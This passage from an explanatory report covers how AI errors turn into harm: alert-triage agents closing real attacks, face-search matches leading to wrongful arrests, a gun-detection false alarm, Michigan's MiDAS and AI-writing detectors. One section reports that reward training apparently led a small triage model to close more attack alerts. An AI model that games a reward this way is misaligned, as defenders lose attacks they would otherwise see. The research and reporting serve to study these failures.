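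The board had justified the restriction partly with a document from its secretary that cited nonexistent legal cases. The Human Rights Law Centre called them "likely AI-generated hallucinations", and *AI injustice* (Banks, 2026) reports that the court heard the secretary had used AI to prepare the document. The invented cases may not have been the only reason the conditions failed. Banks gives the grounds as procedural fairness, legal unreasonableness and uncertainty. Neill-Fraser's conviction still stands. Tasmania's Department of Justice is now reviewing whether AI influenced earlier parole decisions, most of which nobody has challenged in court.

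## How often do AI systems that sort security alerts miss real attacks?

Miss rates vary widely between systems. In one test, five common designs missed 40 to 70 percent of the alerts caused by an attack, while a sixth design using the same language model missed 3 percent. A wrongly closed alert, like a fact missing from a summary, gives nobody a reason to look again.

### Why most alerts are harmless

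A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intrusions. Its main tool collects activity records from many machines and raises an alert when something in them matches a detection rule. Junior analysts then do alert triage, which means deciding whether to close each alert or escalate it to more senior analysts for in-depth investigation.

Most alerts are harmless because people write detection rules broadly. For example, a rule might flag an account that logs in seven times in three minutes. A thief with a stolen password could cause this, but so could an email program that keeps reconnecting. The rule has worked correctly in both cases, and only someone who checks the surrounding activity can tell them apart. Analysts may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of which come from a successful intrusion. Tired analysts overlook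 real attacks, which is one reason companies want AI to review the alerts first.

If an AI system escalates a harmless alert, it wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst can correct the mistake. But if it closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may ever look at that alert again.

The team may also never learn that the system was wrong. According to *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), which used alerts from a working SOC, the correct label for an alert arrives only after an analyst reviews it. An alert closed without review may therefore never get a correct label.

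### Five agent designs on 1,247 alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity, during which an attacker scanned a web server for hidden folders and weaknesses and tried to gain greater control. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

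An AI agent received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating the alert. The researchers tested five widely used agent designs, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The counts below for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other totals in the paper.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
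| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts. Direct-Prompt's overall accuracy of about 93 percent looks good, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks it missed.

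The designs often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one design. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did, but its analysts would then also receive 143 harmless alerts, and the SOC would pay for five investigations of every alert.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. An agent that finds no other activity from a suspicious address may have searched the wrong hour or machine, or the attacker may have done only one thing, which the alert already describes. ReAct closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did.

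Empty searches may not have caused the wrong verdicts, because some alerts may be harder to investigate and lead to both. They also can't explain every miss, because the agent had found at least some records in 391 of the 602 missed detections across the five designs.

The agents missed 211 attack alerts by closing them after investigations that returned no records. They correctly closed another 937 alerts after such investigations, and being right about 82 percent of the time can make this habit look sensible.

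Asking the agent to review its own work made the results worse. The Self-Refine method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors under Self-Refine were false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Under Chain-of-Verification, the agent missed more attacks, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

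In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had not retrieved any new records. It had only reinterpreted what it already had.

The designs also required no stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, even though closed alerts, unlike escalated ones, usually don't get a second look. They made roughly the same number of searches before either decision, but four of the five had fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

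### A design that makes closing harder

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three language-model agents and an ordinary program. The first agent, the Strategist, decides what evidence to look for. The program runs the searches and adds the results to a permanent record, distinguishing searches that found nothing from those that failed to run. The Strategist then proposes a verdict and cites the entries that support it.

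A second agent, the Adversary, receives the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. The third agent, the Judge, decides or requests another round of searches. It may escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closure.

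In one case, the Strategist labeled seven logins to an email account in quick succession as an attack, with 95 percent confidence. The Adversary's counterargument was that no login had failed and all seven came from the same internal address, which would fit an email program reconnecting. The Judge accepted this and correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent, compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It sent analysts 230 alerts, or 18.4 percent of the total, while the other designs sent between 106 and 175. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 were false alarms, so analysts would have more work, but nearly all of the additional alerts would be real attacks. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $2,200 a day.

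AIDA found more attacks, but probably not because its agents debated. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so these reversals caught no additional attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance.

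The Strategist's instructions are a likelier explanation. They tell the agent that closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, that it should try other searches when one comes back empty, and that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself. A SOC could easily add similar instructions to an agent it already uses. But the researchers did not test the instructions separately, so their effect is uncertain.

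### What ALERT-BENCH leaves out

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH had little variety. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225, and neither rule fired on harmless activity. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have done better than AIDA, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody would have known to write that program in advance, but the lack of variety makes AIDA's 3.1 percent miss rate weak evidence about other kinds of attack. AIDA missed all three alerts from one type of scan and one of the two from the attacker's attempt to gain greater control.

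A second set of recordings, with more varied attacks, gave a similar result. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The search found only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close it. Their agreement was a weak check because separate roles help little when every agent relies on the same incomplete search.

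The choice of model also matters. AIDA did as well with the small Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts. The researchers tested the five ordinary designs only with GPT-4.1, so current models might miss far fewer than 40 to 70 percent of attacks.

AI systems may be able to recognize real attacks reliably when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert. The model recognized all 50 attack alerts and correctly dismissed 46 of the 50 harmless ones. In ALERT-BENCH, the agents had to decide what to search for, and many of their investigations failed at that step.

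### Judging alerts without any context

Some tests give the model only the alert. In one, reported in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to sort 178 alerts from a laboratory network, of which 104 were real threats and 74 were harmless. Olmo 3 missed 4 threats and wrongly flagged 67 harmless alerts, while DeepSeek-Reasoner missed 46 threats and wrongly flagged 8 harmless alerts.

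Olmo 3's miss rate of 3.85 percent is close to AIDA's, but the two systems are not similarly useful. Olmo 3 closed only 11 alerts, and 4 were real threats. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, and 7 came from the attack. The difference is partly because threats made up more than half of the laboratory alerts, far more than in a real SOC. Still, a system can easily achieve a low miss rate by closing almost nothing, so a SOC should also check what share of the closed alerts were harmless.

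A much simpler statistical classifier, trained on labelled alerts from the same laboratory, balanced missed threats against false alarms better than any of the language models. It missed about 11 percent of the threats and flagged 13.5 percent of the harmless alerts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the language models received only a short instruction and no examples, but it suggests that a SOC with reliable past labels should try a cheap classifier before paying for an agent.

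Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, measured how much gathering evidence affects a model's verdict. They gave four small models an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". In the first version of the test, the models also received a summary of network activity, with the number of events and the most active addresses. In the second, each model followed a fixed procedure. It chose from a list of prepared searches and searched the text logs for suspicious words. It then summarized the results and gave a verdict, with one more round of searching if necessary.

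The researchers ran each version 100 times per model on records from an attack and 100 times on harmless records. The attack included 286 failed login attempts on one account.

| Model | Attack runs called malicious, summary only | Attack runs called malicious, with searches | Harmless runs called benign, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% |
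| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% |

With only the summary, no model identified the attack. About two-thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain", which makes this less alarming, because a SOC could send those cases to an analyst. Gemma 3 was the dangerous exception because it called every case benign, whether or not there had been an attack.

With the searches, the models identified the attack in 93 percent of runs on average. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time, but it called every harmless run uncertain. If the SOC sent all uncertain cases to analysts, this model would miss no attacks in these runs but would not reduce the analysts' work.

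All 400 attack runs used the same half hour of activity, so the 93 percent figure shows how consistently the models recognized one noisy attack, not what share of attacks the procedure would find. The records came from an earlier version of the collection behind ALERT-BENCH, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### When closing alerts erases an attack

A security operations center (SOC) can miss some of the alerts about an attack and still catch the attack. A single scan can raise more than a hundred alerts, and a SOC that escalates half of them will still detect it. Canale, whose malware tests showed how a detector can mistake unfamiliar software for a threat, also tested alert triage. Those tests counted whole attacks, and an attack counted as erased if the language model closed every alert about it.

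The test used a simulated company with 200 employees. Detection software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model then reviewed each alert along with up to 25 related events and details about the people and devices involved. In a two-day run, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks before the language model reviewed any alerts.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Detected attacks erased (of 39) |
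|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |

The models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but also about a third or more of the attacks that the SOC would otherwise have known about. None of their answers cited an event that was missing from the material they had received, so a check for invented evidence would have found nothing wrong.

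The limits let the model close an alert only if it stated at least 90 percent confidence and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. They recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had erased. The confidence limit works only if a model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Canale also trained a small model for triage, and it stated 90 percent confidence on every answer because every training example contained that number, so the confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert.

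### How a reward can encourage closing

Canale gave the small model further training with rewards, which may have made it too willing to close alerts. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack alert. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If the chance of an attack is p, the expected rewards are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

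sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, that is, when p is below 0.4. A model that maximized this reward would close an alert with a 39 percent chance of being an attack.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of attack alerts of types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 percent across six separate training runs. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but could not test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results. A second round of training on correct examples, without rewards, reduced the share wrongly closed to 13 percent.

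### Deciding in advance what the model can close

Canale's final system left fewer decisions to the language model. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did rare, severe warnings. The model could close other alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 90 percent. The system also had better detection software, which linked evidence about the same person, device or account across the company.

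Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the language model decided. Whether analysts saw the other 25 depended on the model, Gemini 4, which dismissed none of them and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. That is still a much lower rate than 12 of 39, but its perfect result in the first three periods was partly luck.

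In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. No attack was lost as a result, because each had at least one other alert that stayed open. The better detection software produced many of these additional alerts. Canale estimates that only four attacks would have been lost without the fixed rules limiting what the model could close. In one of the periods, replacing the earlier detection software with the better version raised the share of attacks that reached analysts from 37 to 67 percent, with the same model and the same number of false alarms.

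The system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The detection software never flagged the remaining 67, so the language model had no alerts about them to close. Limits on the model can't prevent misses of this kind.

These results come from a simulation that was easy in some ways. Every system kept complete records, and there were about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. In a real company, attacks would be much rarer and false alarms would make up more of the analysts' work. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found the simulated intruders only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

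Another way to set limits is to test an agent before letting it close more alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an agent for a working industrial SOC whose authority expands only if it misses none of the high-risk alerts in a set of past cases. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but a perfect record on past cases is a weaker guarantee than it seems. An agent that misses 3 percent of attacks still has about a 5 percent chance of catching 100 out of 100, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. Past cases also can't show how the agent would handle a new type of attack.

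### How much autonomy practitioners allow

There is little evidence from live security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 87 studies, classified only 9 as based on production or field evidence, including 2 of the 26 studies about triage.

Reddit posts give some idea of how security staff use these tools. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Most posters who described using language models in investigations treated them as assistants, for example to connect events or suggest explanations. Others let a model propose a verdict that an analyst had to approve. One team let a model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and pass only the unusual ones to a person.

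Only five posts described full autonomy. In one, a security chief wrote that the company's system could disconnect computers and disable suspicious accounts by itself.

Opinions in the posts were mostly favorable about the tools' capabilities (174 posts favorable, 97 unfavorable) but mostly unfavorable about their reliability (3 favorable, 55 unfavorable) and autonomy (6 favorable, 41 unfavorable). One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than 2, while another person's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents.

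The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than their colleagues are. The numbers are counts of posts, so they do not measure what share of SOCs allow any particular level of autonomy. The discussions also predate the current models.

In 18 posts, practitioners praised the tools for sorting alerts accurately or removing false alarms. They may well be right about the false alarms, since a shorter queue is easy to notice. But Canale's models also removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, and they discarded about a third or more of the detected attacks in the process. An analyst looking only at the remaining alerts would have seen no sign that attacks were missing.

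## How does a wrong AI match become a false accusation?

A person wrongly flagged by an AI system may go to jail, whereas a false alarm about a harmless login only takes up some of an analyst's time. An officer, a witness or a judge usually has to accept the match before anyone is jailed. In many known cases, they accepted it without checking it against anything except the person's appearance.

### What a similarity score measures

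Police use face search when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it. It compares this template with the templates of photographs in a gallery, such as mug shots or driver's license pictures, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The officer receives a list of the highest-scoring people.

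The list shows the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect, even when the suspect isn't in the gallery. In that case, everyone on the list is the wrong person. If he is in the gallery, he may still be far down the list, below several lookalikes.

A score of 93 percent means that two templates are close on that system's scale. Other systems score from 0 to 1,000, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man. Similarity scores usually aren't calibrated, so a score of 93 percent doesn't mean a 93 percent chance that the pictures show the same person.

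Even a correct match does not establish guilt. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 check after a face search correctly identified him in a bank's video. Vernau, who spent three days in jail, had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch that day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

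### How often would a match be right?

Suppose a gallery contains 8 million faces, and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. Suppose also that there is a 45 percent chance that the culprit is both in the gallery and found by the search. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system. In 100 searches, they give

false matches: 100 × 8,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 800

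correct matches: 100 × 0.45 = 45

share of matches that are right: 45 ÷ (45 + 800) ≈ 5.3%

Even with an error rate of one in a million, each search produces about eight false matches because it makes 8 million comparisons. An officer who picked one of the matches at random would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

Choosing the highest-scoring match would improve the odds, but that match would still be wrong in at least 55 of the 100 searches, because in those 55 the culprit is not among the matches.

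The number of false matches depends heavily on the size of the gallery. With 250,000 faces, the software would make only 25 false matches in 100 searches, and 64 percent of all matches would be right if the 45 percent chance stayed the same. That chance would probably fall, because a smaller gallery is less likely to include the culprit. Some real galleries are much larger than the one in the example. FACES, a system that many Florida police agencies use, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

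These numbers are illustrative, and no reliable ones exist for ordinary police work. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

Error rates can also differ between groups. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as it misidentified White men. If the false match rate in the example were ten times as high for one group, innocent members of that group would be ten times as likely to appear among the matches.

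### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon is a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida. Most of the following details are allegations from his lawyers' complaint, and no court has ruled on them.

On the night of November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used a cell phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The manager later told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer.

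O'Connell sent pictures of the suspect to nearby police agencies. On December 15, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run them through a face search. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other people the search had returned or warn that the result was only a lead.

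That afternoon, O'Connell called Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the video. O'Connell did not record the call in the case file.

On January 10, 2024, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she said she knew him by sight. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

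Two days later, an analyst searched license plate records for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county around the date of the incident. This was weak evidence of innocence, since plate cameras don't cover every road and he could have traveled another way. But the search was one of the few checks that did not depend on his face, and it did not support the match.

Nobody worked on the case for the next six months. On July 31, O'Connell requested an arrest warrant. His application included the 93 percent figure and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, the phone call, Dillon's distant home and the suspect's regular visits. Without those facts, the judge who signed the warrant the next day had little chance of catching the error.

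A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges almost two months later. Dillon says that he could not work for about a month and that people still ask him about the accusation.

Police had better ways to identify the suspect. He had collected food without ordering at the counter, which suggests that he had ordered online. The restaurant's order or payment records might have contained his name, and if he was a regular customer, older footage might have shown him more clearly. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never asked for the records or the older footage.

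The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment, except to say that the State Attorney's Office makes the decision on a warrant. Under their written policy, face search results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers are to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The policy has no instructions for making that determination, so an officer could reasonably think that a photo lineup was enough.

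### Why a witness may only repeat the match

The manager's choice depended on the same resemblance as the software's match, so it was not independent evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the culprit. The other five people in a photo lineup normally resemble the police's suspect, in this case Dillon, so they are likely to look less like the culprit than he does. An honest witness with a good memory may therefore choose the same person as the software.

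Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told The Washington Post that the lookalike may resemble the culprit so closely that many people could not tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

Extending the earlier calculation shows how little such a lineup adds. Suppose police put each of the 845 matches into a separate lineup, and witnesses pick 27 of the 45 real culprits, or 60 percent. If witnesses also picked 10 percent of the 800 innocent people, or 80, then 25 percent of the 107 people picked would be guilty. But if the innocent people looked so much like the culprit that witnesses picked half of them, or 400, only 6 percent of the people picked would be guilty, barely more than the 5 percent before the lineup.

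The same problem arises when an officer compares the two pictures. In Michigan, a trained image examiner picked Robert Williams from hundreds of search results and later described in detail how his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of a watch thief. She was wrong, and Detroit police arrested Williams partly because of her finding.

A match can also seem better supported when people repeat it without saying where it came from. In Maryland, a bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraud suspect. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. This made a single computer match look like an identification backed by another police investigation. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to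 Maryland, spent six months in jail. In the West Midlands, a football game that Copilot had invented was similarly repeated without its source.

Police can also influence a witness directly. In the St. Louis area, a face search led police to Christopher Gatlin as a suspect in an attack on a security guard. The guard, who had a brain injury from the attack, first pointed to another man in a lineup. He picked Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the men in hats. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification after watching a recording of the lineup, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

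### Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury

In North Dakota, the problem may have begun with the picture police searched. A woman involved in a series of bank thefts had used a fake ID, and an investigator ran its photograph through face recognition software. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to the lawsuit, the software returned a social media picture of her. The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match might have led police to the wrong woman. Lipps says she did not look like the thief in the surveillance video.

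Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she was in custody until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the case. Her bank records had shown she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The match may not explain her whole detention, because part of it was for unrelated alleged probation violations in Tennessee. Fargo's former police chief acknowledged "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the face recognition tool. But the city denies her allegations and has asked a judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

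In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He told the Guardian that he had never been there. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual comparison after the face search, but a lookalike is likely to pass that kind of check.

### How many wrongful arrests are known?

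The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests in the United States, including Vernau's and Gatlin's. Police failed to check alibis in six and to collect important evidence in five, as Lazzaro reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (2025). In three they ignored physical differences, and in two they ignored evidence that contradicted the match. Seven of the eight people were Black.

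The newspaper also checked whether police had arrested people on a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It identified 75 departments that used face recognition. Of these, 40 shared records, and 23 of those gave enough detail to judge. Fifteen of the 23 had made such arrests, which is strong evidence that the practice extends beyond a few careless officers. The figure can't be applied to all US police, because departments chose whether to share their records. Some of the people arrested this way were probably guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, one of four such suspects pleaded guilty to theft.

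The ACLU's count of wrongful arrests is higher. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April 2026, and the count in Dillon's complaint had reached 15 by July. In more than half of those 15 cases, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs.

Even this list is incomplete. The April version leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Florence police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the check, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Other cases may never become public, since police often don't say they used face recognition. Gatlin's charging document, for example, said only that he "has been identified".

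The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches US police run or how many lead to a correct arrest.

Policies that treat matches only as leads have not reliably prevented these arrests. Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess in August 2025 for fraud and theft that he did not commit. Under their policy, a match was a lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026), the campaign group Ban the Cams' summary of local television reporting, says officers allegedly relied on the match anyway. Osorio's lawsuit says the Florence department had a similar policy.

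### The police case for face search

Police argue that face search is valuable when officers use it to decide whom to investigate. The illustrative calculation supports this argument, because narrowing 8 million people to eight or nine, with a 45 percent chance that the culprit is among them, saves a lot of work. If officers can then check where each person was at the time, or compare fingerprints, they may soon find the right one. But the list becomes dangerous when they arrest someone on it for looking similar to the culprit.

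The investigation of the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol is probably the best-known example of the benefits of face recognition, which police credit with helping to solve the case. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions, but federal investigators used face recognition alongside phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, so the convictions don't show how much it contributed.

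London's Metropolitan Police has published figures for a different use of facial recognition, in which live cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. It reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and only 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces. A live watchlist is much smaller than a national gallery, and an officer can speak to the person and check their identity on the spot. The figures are good evidence that the technology can work with small lists and clear images, but little evidence of how well it works when searching millions of photographs for a blurred face.

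Biometric Update, a trade publication, argues that the wrongful arrests result mainly from poor police work, not the software. Dillon's case largely fits that view, because officers could have ruled him out in several ways. But the software selected Dillon, who was innocent, and produced a number that made him look guilty. Even the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, the Florida agency that runs FACES, now says that the system's results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must establish probable cause independently.

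### A bag of chips at a Baltimore County school

On October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection system, which analyzes video from the school's cameras, flagged a suspected firearm. Armed police arrived about 20 minutes later, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

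People had reviewed the alert before the police came. Omnilert told the BBC that its own staff looked at the image and passed it to the school system's security team within seconds. That team decided there was no weapon and canceled the alert, according to a letter the principal sent to families.

But the principal had also received the alert and did not realize that the security team had canceled it as an error. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support.

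Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent said the system had done its job by alerting people to look. The software and the security team did work as intended, but the arrangement as a whole did not. Sending an alert to several people at once saves time if there is a real gun, but a cancellation must then reach everyone who received the alert, including anyone who has already acted on it.

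### Unemployment benefits in Michigan

An automated system can also make the accusation itself. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared people's benefit claims with employers' records. It mostly applied fixed rules and was much simpler than a modern AI model.

When the records disagreed, MiDAS could send the person a questionnaire and find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the agency collected it by taking wages and tax refunds. Until 2015, this could happen without any employee looking at the case.

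The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in August 2017.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people took part, but they may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned at random, and employees may have handled the ones with clearer evidence. Even with people involved, the error rate was 44 percent, which is very high for findings of fraud. In some of these cases, an employee may have read only the mismatch that MiDAS had found and signed off on it.

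Some people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid because they or their employer made an honest mistake. MiDAS could detect that two records disagreed, but fraud requires intent, which neither record showed.

### Students whom detectors accuse of using AI

Universities and schools use AI-writing detectors to estimate whether a student's essay came from a language model. Many detectors rely partly on how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases, so their writing can look AI-generated.

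In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of the essays to AI. They made far fewer mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors are old and the sample was small, so the 61 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for current products.

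The study also shows why a second detector is a poor check on the first. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on no more than about 3, since 91 × 0.61^7 ≈ 2.9. A teacher who ran one of those 18 essays through several of the detectors would have seen them all agree and might have become certain that the student had cheated.

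Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI-writing detector in 2023. Turnitin had claimed that the detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human writing, and Vanderbilt calculated that, at that rate, around 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted in a year could have been wrongly flagged.

Staff at Australian Catholic University referred nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent concerning AI, according to documents obtained by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. The university called the figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some of those students may have used AI without leaving enough proof, so the dismissal rate doesn't measure how many accusations were false. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

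A student who wrote the essay can have notes, earlier drafts or a document's editing history, which may be better evidence than any detector's result. They don't prove authorship beyond doubt, but unlike a second detector's result, they don't depend on how predictable the finished essay sounds.

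## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors but miss many. In one experiment, programmers recognized only 49 percent of the incorrect checks that an AI model had written for their code. In another, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of their mammograms correctly when they were shown a wrong answer that they believed came from an AI system.

### What a review catches and what it costs

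Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them (2 percent) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors misses 60, while one who catches 40 percent misses 120. At two minutes per output, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. The better reviewer therefore spends about 2.4 hours per error caught, and the weaker one about 4.2.

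A second reviewer who also catches 70 percent would cut the 60 remaining errors to 18, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook missing facts, for example, the second may find few of the errors that the first missed.

Reviewers also reject outputs that are right. Suppose the better reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs, or 490, and replaces each with a wrong answer. Even if the reviewer fixes all 140 errors caught, the total rises from 200 to 550:

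60 missed + 490 introduced = 550

In this example, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly rejects more than about 1.4 percent of the correct outputs (140 ÷ 9,800). An organization can avoid most of this harm by sending rejected outputs for another check instead of letting the reviewer's answer take effect immediately. The 490 wrong rejections would then mainly take extra time.

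### Why people miss errors

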